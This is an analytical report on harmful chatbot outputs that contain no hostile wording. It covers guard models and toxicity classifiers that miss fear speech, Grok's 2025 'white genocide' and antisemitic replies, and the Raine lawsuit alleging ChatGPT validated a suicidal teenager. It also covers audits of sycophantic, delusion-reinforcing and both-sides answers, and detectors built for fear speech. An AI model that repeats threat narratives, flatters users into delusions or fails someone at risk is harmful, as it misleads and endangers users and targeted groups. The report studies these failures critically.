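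A language model can also follow the passage's argument. The first sentence makes a general claim about a people, the second applies it to this town, and the third sets a deadline. The threat comes from combining them, so any model that can summarise the passage accurately has understood the threat. A classifier trained to detect insults may not learn to combine the sentences, because detecting insults doesn't require it.

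The test results give this case some support. When judging texts under several policies, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard got every label right for 43.6 per cent of them, compared with 32.1 per cent for the model OpenAI built it from, so training a model to apply policies helps. It also slightly outscored GPT-5-thinking, a much larger model. OpenAI recommends the method for harms that are new or highly nuanced, and for developers with too few examples to train a good classifier. These conditions all apply to fear speech, for which the WhatsApp team had fewer than 5,000 labelled messages. Language models have also improved a great deal since those tests in October 2025.

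So the limitation that made Perspective unsuitable is not built into newer systems. But a developer still has to write the rule, since none of the standard definitions mentions fear speech, and the rule above is far too broad. It would also forbid these two answers:

- An armed Varrin group burned three villages last week, and the army has told residents to leave.
- The National Party says the Varrin are driving other families out. Land records show that this is false.

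An exception for answers that report a claim in order to correct it would allow the second answer, because the correction is in the text. The first answer should be allowed if it is true and forbidden if it is invented, but a guard can't determine which from the wording. It would also be unclear whether the exception covers an answer that repeats the party's claim for four paragraphs and rebuts it in one sentence, or one that describes the claim as something "many residents believe".

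Trained human annotators with written guidelines still disagreed about many fear-speech messages, so a vague policy would probably give inconsistent results with any model. A precise policy could work better than those guidelines did, but this would need testing.

Small changes to a prompt can also affect a guard's performance. Google warns that ShieldGemma is "highly sensitive" to how a developer describes a safety principle, and may behave unpredictably when a text is ambiguous or nuanced. Letting a guard reason first does not always help. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) describes a small guard that accepts custom policies and can work with or without written reasoning. On one benchmark, reasoning raised its score from 0.72 to 0.83 for a game developer's policy but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 for a film producer's. On another, reasoning lowered its general safety score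 from 0.91 to 0.86.

A developer needs a set of labelled examples to test whether a fear-speech policy works, though far fewer than it takes to train a classifier. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard.

Checking facts is harder for guard models. In its model card for Llama Guard 4, Meta acknowledges that judging defamation and election falsehoods may require up-to-date knowledge, and recommends more complex systems where accuracy on these matters is critical. Much fear speech makes factual claims of the same sort. OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, without letting it search the web. It answered 14 per cent correctly and 82 per cent incorrectly. OpenAI was testing it as a chatbot, which isn't its intended use, but a guard with those results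 can't be relied on to judge a claim about who owns the houses in a particular town. A guard with access to a search engine might be able to check the claim, though more slowly.

A guard model also lacks most of the context that the Dangerous Speech Project considers necessary. Llama Guard 4 takes the whole conversation as input, which is an improvement on Perspective, but the conversation doesn't show whether the town had a riot last week, or whether the user is a worried tenant or somebody writing a leaflet.

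A guard model can only assess the text it receives. OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard takes too much time and computing to run easily on all of a platform's content, so it uses smaller classifiers to choose what its own Safety Reasoner examines. Suppose a developer does the same with fear speech, and the first classifier passes on 46 per cent of it, the share of implicit hate that OpenAI's older endpoint caught on ToxiGen. The other 54 per cent would never reach the guard model, however accurate it was. OpenAI sets its first classifiers to catch as much as possible, and a lower threshold would reduce the loss. But a developer who puts a toxicity classifier in front of a guard model could easily miss the fear speech that the guard model was supposed to catch.

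## Grok and the "white genocide" replies

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Anyone on X can tag Grok under a post, and its reply appears publicly in the thread. On Wednesday 14 May 2025, many of these replies abruptly turned to the claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide.

### What happened in May

The claim was already in the news. Two days earlier, the United States had admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often repeated the claim. A South African court had found in February that it was untrue, according to Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025).

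Most people who received the replies had asked about something else, such as a baseball player's salary or the location of a landscape. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok's answer began by calling the claim of white genocide "highly controversial". In Euronews' *Why was Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok preoccupied with ‘white genocide'?* (2025), Golbeck said that it hardly mattered what anyone asked, so somebody had probably hard-coded the response and made a mistake.

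xAI confirmed part of this late on Thursday. Its statement, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Someone had made the change at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, Pacific time, and it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The statement didn't name the person or quote the instruction.

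Grok posted off-topic replies for several hours, according to Platformer, and many were later deleted. CNBC's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed’* (2025) reproduced the behaviour from several accounts on Wednesday but got a different answer by Thursday morning. Axios saw screenshots that users said came from the previous few days, but couldn't verify them. If they were genuine, some of the replies came before the change that xAI blamed.

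Grok's own explanations are poor evidence. Its answer to CNBC on Wednesday was that it appeared to have received an instruction to discuss white genocide, and its answer on Thursday was that it had not. The Wednesday answer cited news reports and X posts about the incident, so it may only have repeated other people's guesses.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the website GitHub, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to hire a team to monitor the replies around the clock. This was the second such incident that year. In February, a prompt change had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, and xAI had blamed an employee.

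Few people probably saw any one reply on X. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from 7 March to 28 May 2025 and found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. Most people who saw the May replies probably saw them in screenshots and news reports, usually with a warning attached. But 54 per cent of the requests in the sample sought information or asked Grok to verify something, so many of the people Grok did reach wanted a fact.

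### Were the replies fear speech?

The "white genocide" narrative made up 7 per cent of the fear-speech posts that Saha and colleagues identified on Gab. In one popular post, a user put the number of white people killed at 80,000, called it an ongoing genocide and complained that nobody was talking about it. The post received 588 likes and 282 reposts.

Grok's replies were more guarded. Two of the replies in the table come from Thompson's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (2025), and one comes from Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on ‘white genocide’ in South Africa* (2025).

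| The user's request | What Grok added | Position on the threat | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is this landscape? | Farm attacks are "real and brutal", and distrust of "mainstream denials" is "warranted" | Leans towards asserting it | Axios |
| Does Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spread misinformation? | "I'm instructed to accept white genocide as real", but the truth is "murky" | Leaves it open | Thompson |
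| How often has HBO changed its name? | Some call it real, courts and experts blame general crime, and Grok is "skeptical of both narratives" | Leaves it open | Engadget |
| Are these facts about a baseball pitcher right? | The claim is "highly debated", and courts have called it "imagined" | Disputes it, after giving the case for it | Thompson |
| Is this true? (a dog-show photo) | The claim is "highly controversial", but some see targeted violence | Presents it as disputed | Euronews |

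None of the five replies simply asserts that a genocide is happening. The landscape reply comes closest, because it tells readers to distrust people who deny that attackers choose victims by race, but it also says that crime affects all races and that Grok doesn't support violence. By Buyse's criteria, it has a diagnosis but no remedy or call to act. It also doesn't name a group to fear, although many readers would assume the danger comes from Black South Africans.

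Journalists chose these examples because they were strange, and many other replies have been deleted, so nobody can say what share leaned towards asserting the threat. A reply that called the claim disputed could still do harm, because treating both sides as equally doubtful makes a claim that a court has rejected look stronger than it is.

Buyse's definition also requires an aim to instil fear. Nothing in the published record shows that Grok had one, and it followed the instruction even when replying to dog photos, which suggests a badly written prompt. If anyone meant to frighten readers, it was the person who changed the prompt. An instruction to accept the genocide as real would point to such an aim, but an instruction to treat the subject as an open question could have produced most of the replies in the table. Without the wording of the instruction, it is safest to say that Grok repeated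 a fear-speech narrative, in one case with some endorsement, and that the intention behind the change is unknown.

### The antisemitic posts in July

Grok's next major failure, on 8 July, was much cruder. It claimed that a woman in a screenshot, whom it named as Cindy Steinberg, was celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and then remarked on her surname. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, it answered "Adolf Hitler, no question", according to CBS News. Users pointed out that Grok had the wrong person and seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. It acknowledged the error several times but continued to make antisemitic comments.

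xAI again blamed its own instructions. It traced the behaviour to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. The update was active for 16 hours. The instructions it blamed told Grok not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, according to the television station KEYT. xAI froze Grok's account on X that evening, although people could still use the chatbot privately.

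The software developer Simon Willison looked for the first of these instructions in the prompt history that xAI had begun publishing after the May incident, but it wasn't there. Publishing the prompts had therefore not shown outsiders the text that xAI blamed.

A toxicity classifier would probably have scored the praise of Hitler higher than the May replies, though no one has published scores for either set. Other July posts would have been harder to catch. When asked to explain its remark about the surname, Grok wrote that people with names like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism, especially the anti-white variety". This contains no insult, but it presents Jews as a recurring source of hostility to white people, so it is also close to fear speech.

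### What the two episodes say about filters

The May replies were polite, so a filter for rudeness could have let them all through. Some of the July posts were openly hateful, and a working hate-speech filter should have stopped those. Lowering a threshold or turning on a filter might have prevented many of the July posts but would have done little about the May replies.

That comparison is hypothetical, because xAI hasn't said which filters were running on either day. After the July posts, it announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". It may have added a filter where there was none, made an existing one stricter, or changed something else. If nothing was checking the replies in May, the episode shows only that a chatbot can produce this kind of text, not whether a classifier would miss it.

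Researchers could run the text from the surviving screenshots through several classifiers. According to PolitiFact, Grok's replies on X are often under 450 characters, short enough for Perspective to process in full. The scores would show how those classifiers rank the texts, but not what xAI's system did.

A filter that compared each reply with the question might have worked better in May, since most of the replies had nothing to do with what the user had asked. It could have blocked those replies without any policy on race or fear. It wouldn't have helped if Grok had given the same answer to someone who asked about South African farms.

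*@GrokSet* shows how a toxicity score can mislead researchers. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected over a million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and early October 2025, a period that includes both episodes. They ran the toxicity classifier Detoxify on Grok's replies, and it flagged 366 (0.09 per cent), none as a threat or an identity attack. Most of the flagged replies were obscene or casually rude, often because a user had asked Grok to play a character or had sworn at it first.

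Migliarini and colleagues call safety failures in the data "a fringe phenomenon", but their three annotators read only the replies that Detoxify had flagged. They probably would not have seen calm replies warning that white farmers face extermination, however many the dataset contained. The figure of 0.09 per cent is a reasonable estimate of how often Grok was rude, but it can't be used as a rate of harmful replies in general.

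More surprisingly, the study found no identity attacks in July. The most likely reason is deletion, as Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst posts before they collected the data. They also sampled only about 150 conversations every six hours in July, half their usual number. The category counts add up to exactly 366, which suggests that the study put each reply in only one category, so some identity attacks may be among the 117 replies listed under general toxicity.

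### Audits of other chatbots

No published audit measures how often chatbots produce fear speech, but two come fairly close.

In *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues tested seven chatbot set-ups in November 2024, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity and Grok. They wrote questions about nine conspiracy theories in the voice of a "casually curious" user. Two of the theories were threat narratives about groups: the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace white populations, and the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating people's pets. The researchers coded about 630 answers for ten features, such as whether the chatbot countered the claim with facts or gave both sides equal weight.

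The chatbots regularly countered the two threat narratives with facts, and they expressed open disapproval more often on these topics than on any others. The coders agreed least about disapproval, though, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65. The published text doesn't give a failure rate for either topic. Across all nine topics, the chatbots countered the theory in 78 per cent of answers to leading questions and 73 per cent of answers to neutral ones, so a question that assumed the theory was true did not make them more likely to accept it.

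Grok was an outlier even then. Both of its versions often gave conspiracy theories and established facts similar weight, and its "Fun Mode" did so most consistently. The guardrails worked in some cases. For example, even Fun Mode did not give a both-sides answer to a question that falsely linked Israel to the 9/11 attacks.

The audit used one question at a time, but a determined user can keep pressing a chatbot. In *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?*, Kryshtal (2026) tested nine model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, each in 90 three-turn conversations set in conflicts such as those in Myanmar, Ukraine and the Balkans. Another model scored every conversation from 1 to 10 for insensitivity to the conflict, and a score of 7 or more counted as a failure.

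| Configuration | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with extended thinking | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% |
| Grok 3 Mini, with reasoning | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 47% |

These failures include denying genocide, missing ethnic slurs and treating an established atrocity as a matter of opinion, so the rates aren't rates of fear speech. One conversation comes close to fear speech, though. A user who said they were preparing a medical charity's assessment used a slur for the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, and suggested that recognising them might encourage illegal migration. Grok 4 didn't object to the slur, and its answer included "concerns about migration or security risks" as if they were neutral background.

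Grok 4 failed 60 per cent of the scenarios with coded language, or nine of the 15 implied by the design, while the best models failed none. Failures were more widespread when users pressed for "balance", with five of the nine configurations failing at least 80 per cent of the time. Grok 4, for example, agreed to remove the word "genocide" from the title of a summary about Srebrenica, where international courts have ruled that genocide took place. The May replies had a similar fault, although no user had asked for balance.

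The scoring is a weakness. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the models under test and might favour answers like its own. Its scores agreed well across five runs on the same conversations, with an alpha of 0.81, but this shows only that the judge was consistent. Two peacebuilding practitioners scored a sample to help calibrate the scale, but the paper gives no figure for how closely the judge's scores matched theirs.

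Either audit could have missed the fault behind the May replies. Kryshtal reached the models through a service for developers, but the faulty instruction was in the prompt for Grok's reply bot on X. FitzGerald's team asked directly about the conspiracy theories, so they could not have seen a chatbot bring one up in reply to an unrelated post, such as a photo of a dog. An audit run on 12 May would also have missed the prompt change, which was made on 14 May.

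### A recurring behaviour or one product's fault?

Unprompted threat narratives look like a fault in one product, Grok. The May episode is the only case documented in this report of a chatbot raising such a claim across many unrelated conversations, and it stopped within about a day. The audits of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude found no similar episode, though they weren't designed to find one.

xAI's trouble controlling Grok has clearly recurred. The company blamed changes to its instructions in February, May and July 2025. In March 2026, X was investigating Grok again, this time for racist and hateful posts that it had written in response to users' prompts, according to OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). That summary doesn't say whether the posts presented any group as a threat.

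A milder form of the problem is more common. When users insist on balance, models from several companies will treat a well-established atrocity as an open question, and some will accept a hostile description of a minority without comment. Models differ widely in this, which suggests that developers can reduce it. But a user who already fears a group may get a polite answer that does not lessen the fear, and neither audit measured how often that happens.

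## Polite answers that harm the user: delusions and self-harm

A chatbot can also harm its user while sounding warm and friendly. It may confirm a delusion or fail someone who is thinking about suicide. Such answers differ from fear speech because they harm the reader and need not target an outside group. Neither kind of output contains hostile language for a filter to detect. But OpenAI's moderation service has a category for self-harm and none for fear speech, so self-harm cases can show what happens when a company is already looking for the right kind of harm.

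Much of the concern is about chatbots that agree with users too readily. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that a group called the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people highly confident in outlandish beliefs. The paper traces the problem partly to training on users' feedback. People tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them, so the training makes chatbots more likely to agree.

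A small calculation shows how mild agreement can add up. **The numbers are invented.** Suppose a man thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a haulage firm is watching his house. He tells a chatbot about the lorries he has seen, and it compliments his attention to detail. Later it offers to chart the times they pass, and then it remarks that the chart does seem to show a pattern. If he treats each agreeable answer as evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5, then after ten answers the odds are

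$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.5^{10} \approx 6.4$$

or a probability of about 86 per cent. No single answer raised it by more than about ten percentage points. His mistake is to count the answers as independent evidence when the chatbot would have agreed with him anyway. A reviewer who saw only the compliment, or only the offer of a chart, would have no reason to object to it.

### What the Raine family alleges

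Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The following account of his conversations comes from the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, so it consists of allegations and not findings.

Many of the replies the family objects to were affectionate. When Adam said he was close to his brother, ChatGPT's reply ended with "Still listening. Still your friend." After he described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about that kind of pain. Neither reply contains an insult or mentions self-harm, so a filter checking either one alone would probably let it through.

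Other messages did set off OpenAI's moderation software, which the family alleges scored every message and image Adam uploaded. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with scores above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT would refuse to provide the full text of a copyrighted book.

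On the day he died, Adam uploaded a photograph that showed what he was preparing to do. His family alleges that the software gave it a self-harm score of zero.

The complaint doesn't divide the 377 flagged messages into Adam's and ChatGPT's. An output filter would check only ChatGPT's, where a flag would be a sign that the product had produced something it shouldn't have. A flag on one of Adam's messages would be a sign that he needed help.

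### OpenAI's reply and the other lawsuits

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing described by Insurance Journal (2025), its lawyers wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also wrote that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it, and that he had told ChatGPT that people ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to act.

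OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats without enough context. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed, so outsiders may eventually be able to check more of both accounts.

The complaint itself describes "gentle suggestions to reach out for help, followed by continued engagement", so the two sides may agree about how often ChatGPT suggested getting help. They disagree about whether that was an adequate response from a product that, on the family's account, had months of evidence that he was in danger.

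Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge has since coordinated 13 such cases, including Raine. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. Neither of these procedural rulings decides whether ChatGPT caused a death. Some of the other suits center on delusions. In one, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

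On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The suits' examples of harm include encouraging paranoia and delusions, failing to discourage suicide, and giving dangerous medical advice. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, and Texas followed later in October.

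The Raines are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, so the cause of Adam's death is a central issue. The states' main claim is instead that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. Internal records of flagged conversations could matter a great deal to their case, because they might show what the company knew when it made those safety claims.

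In response to the states, OpenAI says that "no system can be perfect" and that it has built protections for young users that many competitors lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also wants any new rules to apply to the whole industry.

### Detection, aggregation and response

The Raine allegations describe failures of detection, aggregation and response, which need different repairs. Detection is recognising a worrying message, aggregation is combining the evidence from many messages into a judgement about the conversation or the person, and response is doing something useful with that judgement.

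The photograph that scored zero would be a detection failure. A better image classifier, or one that also read the preceding messages, might have caught it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifier sometimes "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. Context also matters when a user presents a question as research for a story, because the question might deserve a straightforward answer on its own but should be alarming after months of messages about suicide from the same person.

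Aggregating flags is harder than counting them because the trend depends on the measure used. The family calls the rise in flagged messages unmistakable, but Adam's use of ChatGPT also grew, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, according to the complaint. If "chats" means messages, the software flagged roughly 1 per cent of them both in the winter and in April. A system that tracked the share of flagged messages would therefore have detected almost no change, even though the weekly number rose about eightfold.

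The weekly number of flagged messages can also mislead, because a classifier that wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless messages would produce about 20 false alarms for anyone who sends 2,000 harmless messages a week. To tell such a person from someone in danger, a system would have to consider how high the scores were and what the messages said. In Adam's case, the 23 scores above 90 per cent and his repeated statements about his intentions were much stronger evidence than the total of 377 flagged messages.

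Response is where the family's case looks strongest to me on its own terms.

Even a rule with a threshold of 90 per cent would have triggered 23 times. A more accurate classifier would have produced more flags, but Adam's conversations would have continued in the same way if nothing acted on the flags.

A company can respond by showing a helpline number, switching the conversation to a more cautious model, refusing certain requests, ending the chat, asking a trained person to review it, or contacting a parent. Each of these can go wrong. For example, ending the chat may cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to, and human review exposes very private messages to strangers. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that ChatGPT had no way to alert real people to an imminent risk, and that the suicide-prevention expert Shelby Rowe thought human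 moderation would raise privacy concerns. OpenAI said at the time that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many of its weekly users showed signs of three kinds of trouble. *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns* gives the percentages. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave that month.

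| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, and signs in a conversation don't amount to a diagnosis. The figures also can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse, since any service with 800 million users will have many who are already ill or in despair.

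The share of messages is smaller still. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.05 per cent of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking or intent, or 500 in every million. In a million messages, a classifier that found 90 per cent of those 500 and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would produce 450 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct.

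This is a good reason not to telephone someone's parents over one flagged message, but a much weaker reason to do nothing, because showing a helpline number to 10,000 people who don't need it does very little harm. A company can reserve intrusive responses for cases where the evidence has accumulated, but only if its system keeps track of that evidence.

### Tests of single questions and long conversations

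In 2025, the researcher Ryan McBain and his colleagues tested three chatbots by asking them questions about suicide, one at a time, that ranged from low to high risk. All three regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions, according to Fortune (2025). They were less consistent on high-risk questions that were worded slightly less directly, and ChatGPT consistently answered some questions that McBain considered red flags.

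Such tests can make a model look safer than it is in a long conversation. The Raine complaint points out that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100 per cent on OpenAI's single-prompt test for self-harm instructions but only 73.5 per cent on a later test with several turns. Length may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says its newer tests were deliberately built around cases that existing models handled poorly, so the later test was probably harder in other ways too. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the safety training may degrade as the exchange grows.

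*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real conversations. Eighteen people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots gave the researchers their transcripts. The researchers selected 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had shown the behaviours they wanted to study. They gave each model the transcript up to one of the user's messages and asked it to write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the reply from 0 to 10 for each of 16 behaviours, and the researchers used a cutoff to turn each score into a yes or no.

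The table shows how often the replies fell into two of the study's categories: behaviours such as endorsing a delusion, where lower is better, and discouraging self-harm or violence, where higher is better.

| Replies | Delusion-linked behaviour | Discouraged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 5.0% |

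Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, seldom reinforced a delusion but also hardly ever discouraged harm. A developer who measured only how often models reinforced delusions would have ranked it above GPT-5.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusion-linked behaviour in 64.1 per cent of replies, and a version of Grok 4.20 did so in about 70 per cent. Newer and larger models were not reliably better.

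Longer conversation histories made the replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Even after they accounted for models copying bad behaviour from earlier answers in the transcript, another 100 messages raised delusion-linked behaviour by about four percentage points and lowered the discouragement of harm by about the same amount.

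The original chatbots' 86.2 per cent is a misleading baseline, because the team chose those conversations for their bad replies. GPT-4o had written most of the originals, yet its rate fell to 50.3 per cent when the team ran it again on the same material. Some of the apparent progress in newer models must come from this selection. The judge's labels also matched human labels only 77.9 per cent of the time. Newer models had to continue conversations that older ones had already taken in a harmful direction, which the newer models might never have done themselves. However, the test leaves out the memory features of real products, which could make the problem worse.

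Some replies are hard to score. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which compared ChatGPT's public interface with its service for developers, a human rater noted that a GPT-5 reply had "both redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence". A yes-or-no label can record only one of those effects.

### Safeguards introduced since

OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of acceptable answers on OpenAI's own tests rose from 27 to 92 per cent for psychosis and from 77 to 91 per cent for suicide.

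The psychosis result probably exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI built that test around cases its earlier models had handled badly. OpenAI also warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Still, *DelusionEval*, which outside researchers ran using other people's conversations, supports the view that OpenAI's models have improved. In that test, GPT-5.4 showed delusion-linked behaviour about half as often as GPT-4 Turbo and discouraged harm nearly five times as often.

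OpenAI has also changed the product around the model. It now moves some sensitive conversations to safer models, offers easier access to crisis helplines and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive a notification if ChatGPT detects possible distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a similar feature that would let adults name a trusted contact, and new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In August 2026, the company introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter guardrails and more parental controls.

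Alerts to parents and trusted contacts address the response failure that the Raines allege, because they notify someone who can act on a flag. They work only if the family has set them up, the parent or friend is safe to tell, and the system detects the risk. In Adam's case, a system that relied on the photograph would have sent no alert, while one that relied on his earlier messages could have sent one weeks before.

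There is much less evidence that these wider measures work. OpenAI's February update describes "encouraging engagement from families" but gives no figures. To judge the alerts, outsiders would need to know how many OpenAI has sent, how many were false alarms, how many crises it missed and how long each alert took to arrive. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether an alert had prevented a death. The coordinated lawsuits may reveal some of the company's records, since the judge combined the cases partly to handle their shared discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence.

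## Classifiers built for fear speech and what they would block

OpenAI's moderation service can flag self-harm because OpenAI defined that category and trained a model to detect it. A company could do the same for fear speech. Perspective gave fear speech low scores because its developers asked raters about rudeness, and a classifier trained on answers to a different question should score it differently.

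A small experiment in Munich gives some support to this idea. Schmid, Greipl and Rieger (2026), in *Subtle cues, major shifts*, showed 141 people, mostly students, an invented social media feed that contained a picture of migrants arriving in Germany. Only the caption varied, and participants rated the post from 1 to 5. (A fourth group saw a joke.)

| Caption | Socially acceptable | Hostile | Likely to incite violence |
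|---|---|---|---|
| Open hostility, such as "All scum!!" | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Fear speech, such as "We are flooded!!" | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Neutral, such as "Situation at the border!!" | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

People found the fearful caption less hostile and more acceptable than the insult, but just as likely to incite violence against migrants. So raters who judge hostility will put fear speech below hate speech, but those judging the risk of violence might not. However, only 27 to 43 people saw each kind of caption, and they were guessing how a post would affect others. "We are flooded!!" is also written as a shout, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers would notice the danger in a calm paragraph about house prices.

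### The Telegram detector

Greipl's team built a fear-speech detector for German Telegram. They started from a list of 3,905 far-right, conspiracy and COVID-19 protest channels and groups, and collected about 6 million distinct posts. Their definition of fear speech covers any entity portrayed as harmful, and their coders sorted posts into six categories.

| Code | Category | What the coder looks for |
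|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fear speech | No threat |
| 1 | Raising concerns | A threat described rationally, with little or no emotive or us-and-them wording |
| 2 | Indirect fear speech | A hint of threat that readers must complete, such as "The next big scam?" |
| 3 | Direct fear speech | An explicit threat and its consequences, in emotive or us-and-them wording |
| 4 | Efficacious fear speech | The same, with a call to action such as "Lock them up!" |
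| 5 | Hostile speech | A threat, but with hostility as the main element |

Greipl and colleagues counted only codes 3 and 4 as fear speech for the detector, because they wanted a conservative measure and expected vaguer posts to make it less precise. But 63 per cent of far-right channels' posts about migration were indirect fear speech, and only 11.5 per cent had code 3 or 4. The detector therefore excludes the most common way these channels spread fear of migrants.

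The scheme also separates fear from concern largely by wording. The passage about the Varrin and the electoral roll contains no word like "disaster" or "collapse", so a coder might well give it code 1. However, its contrast between the Varrin and "the other families" could count as us-and-them wording. A company that copied this scheme for a chatbot could spend a lot of money on a new detector that still misses polite fear speech.

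In a trial on 100 posts, the two main coders agreed on which of six codes to use 94 per cent of the time. Four coders making a yes-or-no judgement agreed 88 per cent of the time. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement, as Fleiss' kappa is. If 13 per cent of the posts were fear speech, as in the team's main sample, the four coders would agree by chance about 77 per cent of the time, and 88 per cent would correspond to a kappa of just under 0.5. That is lower than the raw percentage might lead readers to expect, but better than the 0.36 on WhatsApp and 0.34 on Gab.

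The detector is a version of DistilBERT, a compact language model. The team first trained it on about 3 million unlabelled Telegram posts to adapt it to the channels' vocabulary. They then trained and tested it on 2,460 labelled posts, half of them fear speech. On the 246 posts kept for the final test, it had a macro F1 of 0.79. It detected 82 per cent of the fear speech and wrongly flagged 24 per cent of the other posts.

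### How much of the 21 to 34 per cent is real?

According to the paper's abstract, the detector flagged 21 per cent of the posts in the full collection and 34 per cent of about 317,000 posts on six crisis topics, including COVID-19, migration and the war in Ukraine. Human coders had found fear speech in only 13.3 per cent of their sample of 6,048 posts on the same six topics.

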